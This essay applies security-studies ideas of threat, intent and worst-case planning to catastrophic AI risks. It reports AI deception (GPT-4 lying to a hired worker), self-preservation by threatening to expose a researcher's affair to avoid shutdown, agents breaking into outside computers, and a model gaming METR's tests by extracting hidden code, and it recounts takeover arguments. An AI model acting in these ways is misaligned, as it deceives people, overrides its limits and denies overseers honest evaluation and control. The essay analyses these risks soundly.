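# Security-Studies Concepts of Threat and Speculative Catastrophic AI Risks

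## What a threat is in strategic studies, and which AI dangers are speculative

Strategic studies is the academic study of how governments use military force, and the threat of it, for political ends. It developed in the United States after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave a few states the means to destroy one another quickly, and it is the source of much of the language governments use to discuss dangerous opponents. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed. Threat assessment means judging what an opponent can do and wants to do. A preventive war is one a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

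Strategists, AI researchers and officials now apply these ideas to artificial intelligence. Most of the dangers that concern them have not occurred at the scale they fear, including a pandemic engineered with AI help, an AI system that its operators cannot stop, and a war over a rival's lead in AI. But the ideas arose in a particular situation and reflect its assumptions.

### The field and its original problem

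Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, describes three concentric circles. The innermost, military science, covers how technology, organization and tactics combine to win battles. The outermost, security studies, covers everything that affects the safety of a political community. Strategic studies lies between them and covers how political ends and military means affect each other. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, had defined security studies much more narrowly, as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. He warned that if pollution, disease and recessions all counted as security threats, the field would lose its coherence and the problems themselves would become harder to solve. The end of the Cold War nonetheless brought many proposals to widen the field, which Baldwin (1995) surveyed in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*.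 Walt's definition clearly covers a war over AI, but it covers an AI system that has escaped its operators' control only if military force is involved.

The founders of strategic studies had a narrower concern, which was nuclear war. In 1949 the political scientist Bernard Brodie called for a science of strategy modeled on economics, because both concern the efficient use of limited means. The RAND Corporation, a research body that the US Air Force had set up, gathered mathematicians, physicists and economists to work on nuclear weapons. They had almost no history to go on, since the only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had been against a country that could not retaliate in kind. Betts explains that this lack of precedent made deduction and game theory attractive and freed civilians from deferring to officers. Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, told a general during a dispute,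 "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

So nuclear strategists were also studying something that had never happened. They could make up for the missing history partly because physicists understood fission, fusion and ballistics well enough to tell them what the weapons would do. They also took the opponent as given. Early deterrence theory, as Walt describes it, assumed a hostile and rational Soviet Union and concentrated on making threats of retaliation believable, without asking why Moscow would want to attack. Walt counts this as a weakness because it neglected misperception, domestic politics and diplomacy. But it also helped analysts draw many conclusions from a few assumptions, since they were dealing with one main opponent, known weapons and fixed aims. AI risk is as unprecedented as nuclear war was, but it is much less clear that it involves one main opponent, a well-understood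 technology or fixed aims.

### Threat, hazard, vulnerability and risk

A dam above a town shows the differences between a threat, a hazard, a vulnerability and a risk, words that people often use interchangeably. Saboteurs who have explosives and want to breach the dam are a threat, which is a danger from an actor that has, or may get, both the capability and the intent to do harm. A geological fault under the valley is a hazard, a source of harm without intent. A cracked spillway is a vulnerability because it leaves the dam open to both saboteurs and earthquakes. The risk is the potential for a flood, which depends on how likely the flood is and how bad it would be, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a flood that kills 2,000 people.

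Official usage is looser. *Definitions*, from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, uses a 2010 Department of Homeland Security lexicon that counts natural occurrences as threats too. UNDRR's *Hazard*, an entry in the United Nations' disaster-reduction terminology, includes harmful human activities but excludes armed conflict. For strategy, the important distinction is intent. Under the department's 2008 definitions, which appear in *Appendix E Glossary*, an adversary carries out harmful activities or intends to, whereas an accidental hazard comes from negligence, error or unintended failure.

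Intent changes the arithmetic as well. For natural disasters PreventionWeb's *Hazard* gives risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where exposure refers to the people and property in harm's way. For a deliberate attack, the usual measure of vulnerability is the likelihood that an attack succeeds once someone attempts it, according to the Homeland Security definition in IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*. Expected loss then becomes:

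expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × loss if the attack succeeds

Suppose the chance of an attempt to sabotage the dam is one in fifty each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds is one in four, and a success would kill 2,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a year. Guards who cut the chance of success to one in ten reduce the expected loss to four, provided that the chance of an attempt stays the same. The equivalent assumption is safe for earthquakes, because repairing a spillway does not change how often they occur. Saboteurs, however, may see the guards and give up, which reduces the loss further, or they may attack an unguarded bridge instead. A calculation that treats saboteurs as a hazard misses both possibilities, which strategic studies exists largely to deal with.

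### Three cases of catastrophic AI risk

The calculation that suits AI depends on who or what does the harm, and the catastrophic dangers fall into three cases. In misuse, people do harm with an AI system. In loss of control, an AI system does harm by acting against its operators' wishes, and they cannot stop it. In state conflict, governments fight over AI itself, typically because one of them fears that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep doing so. That fear usually concerns two levels of ability that have no agreed tests yet: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The cases can overlap. A government that rushes may lose control of what it builds, and thieves may use a stolen model to commit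 crimes.

Misuse and state conflict are threats in the ordinary sense because there is human intent behind them. Writers disagree about loss of control. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) treats AI systems, even superintelligent ones, as tools with no goals of their own, and attributes the danger to developers who specify a task badly. A runaway system is then close to an accidental hazard. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead describes a possible opponent that chooses its own goals.

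### A scale of evidence

A risk is speculative when it has no precedent at the scale people fear, so its likelihood has to be estimated from argument and extrapolation rather than from frequencies. Most AI dangers have a real, smaller-scale version, and debates about them make little progress because one side cites that version while the other replies that the catastrophe hasn't happened. It helps to distinguish claims based on harm observed in the world, behaviour researchers have seen in tests, and outcomes inferred by argument.

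Both misuse and loss of control have now caused observed harm. Zweibelson cites scammers who used AI to impersonate a Philadelphia woman's granddaughter. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that in 2026 their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organizations' computers without authorization. States have competed over AI, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips, but there is no record of a war over a rival's superintelligence.

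Tests are a second kind of evidence, mainly about loss of control. Brookings recounts how researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to get past a check for human users by hiring a person, and how the model falsely told that person it had a vision impairment. Nobody had told it to lie. Brookings also cites Anthropic's report on two 2025 models, in which a model sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its work. Researchers arranged these settings, so the results are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but they do show that it can occur. There is no real equivalent to these tests for state conflict. Zweibelson draws on the futures that RAND published in 2025, but these are arguments in story form and so count as inference.

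The claim that AI could take over rests on inference, and the best-known argument for it has steps that can be assessed separately. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, as Brookings retells it, a superintelligent system is given the goal of making paper clips and takes resources from other activities to make more of them. It works out that people may want to stop it, which would defeat the goal, so it begins to protect its own survival. It wins because it is much cleverer than the people who oppose it. The shutdown threat in Anthropic's tests lends some support to the step about survival. Neither the tests nor the intrusions showed anything close to the last step, in which all human resistance fails.

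The argument for a decisive strategic advantage also depends on several steps. In this argument, a laboratory builds AGI and sets many copies of it to work on AI research, the copies produce superintelligence within perhaps a year, and its owner then holds a military advantage that no rival can match or deter. Brookings denied in July 2025 that AI agents were anywhere near doing AI research, but later systems have made that judgement out of date. The steps from AI research to superintelligence and military advantage are still inferences. An AI-assisted pandemic that kills millions is also still an inference, since it requires a group with the will to cause one, a system that supplies the skill the group lacks, and success at every practical step.

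None of this makes these outcomes improbable, because a danger can be speculative and still likely. Policymakers, according to Brookings, tend to dismiss existential risk from AI as "overblown and speculative", but the second word does not imply the first. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* makes a stronger case for dismissal. It lists predicted catastrophes that never came, among them the population bomb and peak oil, and concludes that predictions of AI doom are wrong too. The list is a fair reason for caution about such predictions in general. Yet CSIS exempts global nuclear war, as the one technology-made danger that really was existential, and global nuclear war has never happened either. It differs from the others because the warheads exist and physicists can calculate what they do. The lack of a precedent therefore cannot settle the question against AI risk, and more useful evidence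 would concern what AI systems can do and tend to do.

### What the security concepts presuppose

In the simplest nuclear case, the United States threatened to retaliate if the Soviet Union attacked. For the threat to work, Soviet leaders had to have fairly stable aims, or American planners could not have known which losses they would mind. Each side had to be able to estimate the other's forces, or neither could have judged whether a threat was empty. The Soviet choice also had to depend on the American one, because if Soviet leaders had been set on attacking whatever happened, the United States could have relied only on physical defence. Other security concepts depend on the same three conditions to varying degrees. A security dilemma, for example, arises only if each state reacts to what the other does.

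| Case | Actor with fairly stable aims | Capabilities others can estimate | Incentives that respond to what others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Mostly holds, if anyone can identify the actor | Doubtful | Doubtful for people ready to die |
| Loss of control | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| State conflict | Holds | Doubtful | Holds while neither side expects to win for good |

Capabilities are uncertain in every row, for different reasons. In misuse, it is unclear how much an AI system adds to an amateur's skill, and in state conflict, how far the rival has progressed. Zweibelson points out that AGI development emits no radiation for inspectors to detect, although for now it does need large computing centres, advanced chips and scarce specialists, all of which leave traces. In loss of control, even the builders are unsure what the system can do. Engineers cannot explain a given decision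 by examining a model's billions of parameters, and a capable system might deliberately do badly on a test.

The row for loss of control looks the worst, but it contains different kinds of doubt. If Brookings is right that AI systems have no goals of their own, the conditions about aims and incentives fail because there is no opponent, and the problem belongs to safety engineering rather than strategy. On Zweibelson's account, there is an opponent, but people may be unable to learn what it wants.

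### How far nuclear strategy carries over

Some writers apply nuclear strategy to AI almost unchanged. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the coming step in AI to the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Under the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Others would adapt particular instruments, such as nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation followed the first bombs, but Zweibelson says an AI version would have to come before the first AGI. He is himself among those who reject the broader approach, holding that no conventional strategic or military framework can contain or manage AGI.

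Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, though he writes in his own name. He uses "AGI" for what most writers call superintelligence, and mainly contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which do only what people designed them to do. He argues that AGI could change its own purpose and turn on its operators in ways they might not even detect. From this he infers a new kind of conflict, "phantasmal war", which targets a society's shared sense of what is real. An army would be defeated without leaving its barracks, because its soldiers could no longer tell what was happening or why they should fight. He proposes "techno-eschatology" as a way to think about such a conflict, adapting the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's term for philosophies of war that expect one final battle and no wars after it.

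Nearly all of this is inference. Zweibelson opens with a fictional war between an American and a Chinese AGI in 2030, and he usually writes that AGI "will" do things where the evidence supports only "might". In a note he says there are countless examples of AI systems that deceive people, try to copy themselves or avoid deletion, but he cites none there. Such behaviour would still be far from a system that makes a whole society lose its grasp of reality.

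His practical advice is familiar. He recommends containment of sensitive technology, sanctions, trade restrictions and export controls on chips to keep China and Russia from reaching AGI before the United States or soon after it. This partly contradicts his claim that policies based on outdated concepts will fail. But he separates three struggles: among people racing to build AGI, between those who have it and those who do not, and between people and AGI itself. He allows that conventional thinking about war may serve for the race, and declares it useless only against an AGI that nobody can restrain. He therefore disagrees with the nuclear strategists mostly about loss of control, and recommends the same measures as they do for rivalry between states before AGI arrives.

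## Assessing a threat from capability and intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed threat assessment as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula was part of an argument about disarmament. Greenhough explains in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer wanted states to place their weapons in the custody of the United Nations. If either factor falls to zero, the threat does too, so taking away the weapons would be enough. Analysts were already assessing threats by capability and intent before Singer wrote. In *Rethinking Threat*, Vandepeer (2011) lists American, British and Australian examples from the late 1940s and early 1950s, including a US estimate of November 1950 titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. He doesn't claim that analysts multiplied numbers; they used the two factors to decide what to find out.

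### Why the factors multiply

Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities but no wish to use them that way, while a militia might want to destroy an American city but have only rifles. Multiplying capability by intent sensibly rates both threats close to zero, whereas adding them would rate both as serious. Greenhough points out that when the Soviet Union fell, the Soviet threat disappeared because the intent did, even though most of the warheads remained.

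Expressed as a probability, intent is the chance of an attempt, and capability is the chance that the attempt succeeds. These are the first two terms of the expected-loss calculation for the dam.

Multiplication can mislead when one factor affects the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the product of intent and capability to AI. It treats such formulas as rules of thumb and says that the terms of a related one, risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, do not vary independently. Singer's factors are not independent either. If an AI model makes an attack easier, it may also tempt people who would never have tried before, so that both factors rise. An analyst who revised only the capability estimate would then understate the change in threat.

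### When analysts cannot read intent

Capability usually leaves physical traces, but intent may not have formed yet. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an officer reporting on photographs of a new airfield. The airfield's location and runway length are facts. The officer's conclusion that the airfield is military is a judgement, though a strong one, because every aircraft on it is military. Nobody may be able to know whether the country will lengthen the runway for strategic bombers, because its government may not have decided. What a government would do with superintelligence may be unknowable for the same reason.

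Analysts who cannot observe intent directly often infer it from capability and preparations. In a March 1951 estimate, American analysts considered whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They admitted they could not determine what the Kremlin would choose, so they reasoned from the extent of military and propaganda preparations in the neighbouring Soviet satellites.

Inferring intent from capability can count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst multiplies a rival's capability, scored from 0 to 1, by its intent and, knowing nothing else, gives both the same score. If capability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the perceived threat quadruples from 0.04 to 0.16, although the analyst has learned only that capability doubled. Preparations are better evidence of intent when they would make little sense without a hostile plan, as when an army moves bridging equipment up to a border river.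 Most preparations for advanced AI are weaker evidence, because a country that buys chips and builds data centres may want economic growth, better science, military power or all of them.

The alternative is to assume intent, as early deterrence theorists did when they took Soviet hostility as given. If intent is always set to 1, the threat equals capability, and every improvement in the rival's forces looks like a greater danger. This way of thinking contributed to Americans' mistaken fear in the late 1950s of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles.

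Both methods need an opponent whom analysts can watch. Vandepeer argues that Singer's model is too simple for non-state groups, because agencies developed it to assess clearly defined states and then applied it to groups that are often hard even to identify. He tests the model against the September 2001 attacks in the United States, the 2002 Bali bombings and the 2005 London bombings. Misuse of AI makes the difficulty worse, because the dangerous person may be one user among many, with no organization and no earlier offences for an analyst to study.

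### How intelligence services express uncertainty

The Yugoslav estimate also led American analysts to start worrying about their vocabulary. It described an attack in 1951 as a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the text, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

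Kent and a colleague responded with a table that matched phrases to odds. They first used eleven grades but settled on five because intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a false precision. Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms, which suggests that Kent was right to see a problem.

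The United States now has an official scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI oversees the American intelligence agencies. The standards date from 2007, and according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's website, the director reapproved them in June 2023.

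| ODNI term | Probability | Nearest term in Kent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
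| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 |

The directive separates the likelihood of an event, such as an invasion, from confidence in the judgement, which depends on factors such as the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They must also state the assumptions on which an argument depends, explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong, and where appropriate name indicators that would change the judgement.

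Separating likelihood from confidence has worked badly in practice. A National Intelligence University paper, with information up to April 2019, reported that agencies disagreed about what confidence levels measured and that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also shows that the two cannot be entirely separate. An analyst can plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this judgement is moderate, but it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because a probability close to 100% needs strong evidence.

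### An AI risk claim in estimative form

"AI could help terrorists cause a pandemic" is hard to dispute, because "could" covers every probability above zero. An analyst who followed the directive would have to specify an event, choose a term from the scale and give the grounds separately. The result might look like this, with a judgement invented for the purpose:

> It is very unlikely that, before the end of 2030, a group without trained biologists will use an AI system to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Confidence in this judgement is low, because nobody knows how many groups would try and because some of the laboratory evidence comes from AI models released in 2025. The judgement assumes that hands-on skill will remain a barrier, and the probability would be higher if automated laboratories removed it. An indicator of change would be a trial in which novices with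 AI help succeeded several times as often as novices without it.

This is much better than "could", because a critic can dispute the assumption about hands-on skill and anyone can check in 2031 whether the event happened. But "very unlikely" means a probability between 5% and 20%, which is alarming for an epidemic of that size, and many readers would find the phrase reassuring.

An analyst who thinks the chance is nearer one in a thousand cannot place it on the official scale, which stops at 1%. Dangers with chances of one in a thousand and one in a million both fall below that, although the first is a thousand times more likely. By the reasoning in the Sylvania example, a very low probability needs strong evidence just as a very high one does, so "almost no chance, low confidence" is also suspect.

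Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all, so that officials would know to make contingency plans. He also saw that officials would stop listening if analysts reported many unimportant possibilities. Many of the claimed AI catastrophes are "possible" in Kent's sense, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which to prepare for first.

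### Multiplying three uncertain factors

People who want a ranking therefore try to calculate a number, usually by dividing the danger into steps. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that a particular group will carry out a mass-casualty attack with AI help in a given year. The analyst divides this into the chance that the group intends to attack, the chance that it is able to if it intends to, and the chance that it succeeds if it is able to. The analyst knows only that each of these three chances lies between 0.01 and 0.1.

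lowest value: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

highest value: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

Each factor is uncertain over a tenfold range, so their product is uncertain over a thousandfold range. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected loss is between one and a thousand deaths a year.

A single estimate hides this, and the choice of a middle value is partly arbitrary. Halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 is 0.055, which gives a product of about one in 6,000. An analyst who thinks in multiples would instead choose about 0.032, because it is about three times 0.01 and about a third of 0.1, and would get a product of about one in 32,000. The first product is about five times the second, and the analyst knows nothing about the group that would justify choosing one over the other.

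The extremes are improbable because all three factors would have to be at the same end of their ranges, but how improbable depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. The product then has a two-in-three chance of lying between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 if the errors are independent, but only a one-in-three chance if they rise and fall together exactly. With AI, the errors are likely to be somewhat related, because an analyst who underestimates how much a model helps will underestimate how many groups are tempted, how many acquire the ability and how many succeed.

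A point estimate should therefore be reported with its range and the assumption about how the errors are related. Some decisions don't require knowing the absolute risk. A safeguard that halves the chance of success halves the risk wherever in the range the true value lies, so it is better than an equally costly safeguard that cuts that chance by a tenth. But whether it is worth a billion dollars depends on the absolute risk and on the number of groups. If a hundred groups like this one acted independently, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be between about one in 10,000 and nearly one in ten.

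Better evidence would narrow these ranges. Determining any one factor exactly would reduce the overall uncertainty from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. Capability seems the obvious factor to study first, because researchers can test an AI system but not a terrorist's intentions.

### Measuring what an AI system can do

One common measure of an AI model's capability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures it using software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In other work, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected cheating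 more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. That limit is so high partly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long and informative tasks. Even before that, only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

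More tasks would narrow the intervals, but they would not settle how to score cheating, which depends on the danger in question. An employer who wants a software engineer would count an answer copied from hidden code as a failure, but someone who fears that the model will break into computers would count finding that code as evidence of the skill that matters. The standard method, which gives the lowest value, leaves this skill out, while the method that gives the highest value counts it as the ability to do long engineering projects.

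METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgment may well be right, but it rests more on what similar models can do than on this model's own time horizon. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the text before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An intelligence analyst would also have to report such facts about a source.

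### What AI adds to a novice's skill

For biological misuse, the relevant capability is that of the person using the model. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but those tests do not measure whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial that tested this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

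The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

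The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) achieved in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made people worse, but the result doesn't show that AI made no difference either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

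AI users got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial benefit. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

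The top of the interval is about three and a half times the bottom, a much narrower range than the tenfold ones in the worked example. Although the trial was inconclusive, it makes a tenfold improvement on a typical task very unlikely for novices with those models. It sets no upper limit on what newer models can do, and by October 2026 the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. In other respects, though, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project.

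### Groups that wanted mass-casualty weapons

Estimates of the intent factor for misuse have to rely on past cases, and there are few. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with ample money and trained scientists among its members. In the early 1990s it tried to make and spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths. But its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda tried to develop anthrax in Afghanistan before the American invasion of 2001, but is not known to have produced a usable weapon.

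Aum's intent was very strong, but its biological programme still failed. One common explanation is that it lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice or from a teacher and cannot fully write down. In a laboratory, this includes keeping cultures sterile and judging by their appearance whether cells are healthy. If that explanation is right, a chatbot that supplies written instructions removes only part of the barrier. The novice trial partly supports this, because both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Yet more than half of the novices without AI learned cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. The barrier is therefore lower for some tasks than people assumed, though very few participants completed the whole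 sequence.

The historical record is not a reliable measure of how often groups have had such intent, because two well-known cases are too few and groups that gave up early may have left no trace. A past frequency also might not apply to the future. Some groups may have ignored biological weapons because guns and explosives were so much easier, and would reconsider if AI changed that. FAS lists many kinds of actor that might misuse AI, including criminal syndicates and terrorist organizations, and their aims have little in common.

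### Planning without an estimate of intent

In capabilities-based planning, defence planners prepare for what any opponent could do, without first deciding who it is or what it intends. The US Defense Department adopted this approach in its 2001 review of strategy, ten years after the Soviet collapse left it without an obvious main opponent. A planner might ask how to protect a port against cruise missiles of a certain range, whoever fires them. The planner would then work out which defences would stop such missiles, and which of those are worth their cost compared with protection against other kinds of attack.

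AI developers' capability thresholds follow the same logic. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI systems that improve AI, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it. Anthropic and OpenAI can apply these thresholds without finding a terrorist or estimating how many there are.

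This suits developers, who can test a model before release but cannot question its future users. It also avoids the double counting that occurs when analysts infer intent from capability. METR uses similar reasoning for loss of control. It focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do because it thinks limited capability does more to prevent a catastrophe in current models than good alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers want). METR expects alignment to matter more as models improve, so it regards this focus as a temporary simplification.

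Arithmetic also supports the approach. The chance of an attempt cannot be more than 1, so an estimate that leaves it out is an upper limit on the threat. In the worked example, leaving out intent gives a range from one in 10,000 to one in a hundred. This range is narrower than the original, but it is the chance of a successful attack if the group definitely wants one. Quoting it as the chance of an attack would overstate the danger at least tenfold.

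Assessing capability alone deprives planners of their best means of setting priorities. A capability threshold treats two dangers alike if they require equal capability, even if a thousand times as many people want to bring about one as the other. The resulting safeguards also apply to everyone. FAS notes that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower the barrier to harmful experiments, and that one that finds software flaws serves attackers as well as defenders. If nearly all users are legitimate, a strict safeguard may do more harm than good, but planners cannot tell without estimating how many are not. Assessing capability alone also misses the effect of policies that change intent. If the threat of arrest persuades a group to give up its plans, the danger falls, but the assessment stays the same because the group's capability has not changed.

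Thresholds also depend on how capability is tested. The models of 2025 score above many experts on written biology questions, but laboratory trials with novices found a modest benefit or none. Developers have to decide which test counts, and that requires a judgement about who the likely attackers are. A written test is more relevant if they are trained biologists who need expert advice, and a laboratory trial is more relevant if they are beginners. Some developers apply the stronger safeguards when they merely cannot rule a capability out.

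## Planning for the worst case

A developer that applies its strongest safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability is basing its plans on the worst outcome it thinks possible, regardless of probability. This approach is attractive for AI because it seems to avoid the need for probability estimates, which vary by a factor of a thousand. But people use "worst-case thinking" to mean several practices, some harmless and one reckless.

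### Four uses of a worst case

Managers of a hospital that depends on the public electricity supply can imagine a worst case, such as a week without power in January, to find out what they have overlooked. They can also stress-test the hospital against it by running everything on the generators for a day and seeing what fails. They can do both without judging how likely such a blackout is or committing the hospital to a policy.

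Choosing by the worst case is a bigger step. If the managers have two possible sites for a new ward, they can compare the worst outcome at each and build where it is less bad. Decision theorists call this the maximin rule, because it maximizes the minimum. The managers could go further by treating the blackout as certain and moving every intensive-care patient to another city today.

In security policy, the "one percent doctrine" is the idea of treating a small probability as a certainty. In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind describes how the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, reacted in November 2001 to news that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind coined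 the doctrine's name to describe this remark, and no official document sets the doctrine out.

If a loss of 10,000 has a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 100, so a planner who goes by expected losses would pay at most 100 to remove the danger. A planner who follows the doctrine treats the loss as certain and would pay up to 10,000.

Maximin also ignores probabilities, but it can lead to the opposite advice because the planner must consider the worst outcome of every option, including acting. For example, the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) that Saddam Hussein might have used nuclear weapons if the United States didn't invade Iraq, but that an invasion might have spread violence across the Middle East. A planner following the one percent doctrine would consider only the first danger, while one using maximin would have to compare both.

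### The argument for choosing by the worst case

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the circumstances that favour the second option are 99% likely, that option yields 14.9 on average and the first yields 6.99, and hardly anyone would follow the rule.

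The argument for worst-case planning in special cases starts from missing probabilities. Without them, a planner cannot weight each option's outcomes by likelihood and average them, so the options have to be compared in some other way. If one of the possible losses is also irreversible, the planner cannot correct a failed attempt and has to compare the two ways of being wrong. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon does this for climate change, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Her two errors are "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions they turn out not to need, and "Methane Nightmare", in which they take no precautions and the planet becomes barely habitable. She argues that the second is so much more unjust to the people who suffer it that precautions are due even though nobody knows how likely it is.

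*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for accepting this conclusion. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for precaution. If better tests established that some AI catastrophe had a probability of exactly 1%, someone averse only to ambiguity could go back to weighting outcomes by their probabilities, while someone who avoids risk would remain cautious. Either attitude can also be moderate, giving the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else.

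The best-known attempt to say when maximin is defensible comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who in 2006 adapted conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Gardiner offered the result as the core of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to put off preventing it. He requires that:

1. knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure;
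2. the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A homeowner pays a small sum, which matters relatively little, to rule out a ruinous loss from a fire, which is a realistic danger.

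AI catastrophes largely meet the condition about likelihoods, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely loss of control or a war over superintelligence is. Misuse is a partial exception, since the trial with novices reduced the uncertainty about one of the factors in its likelihood.

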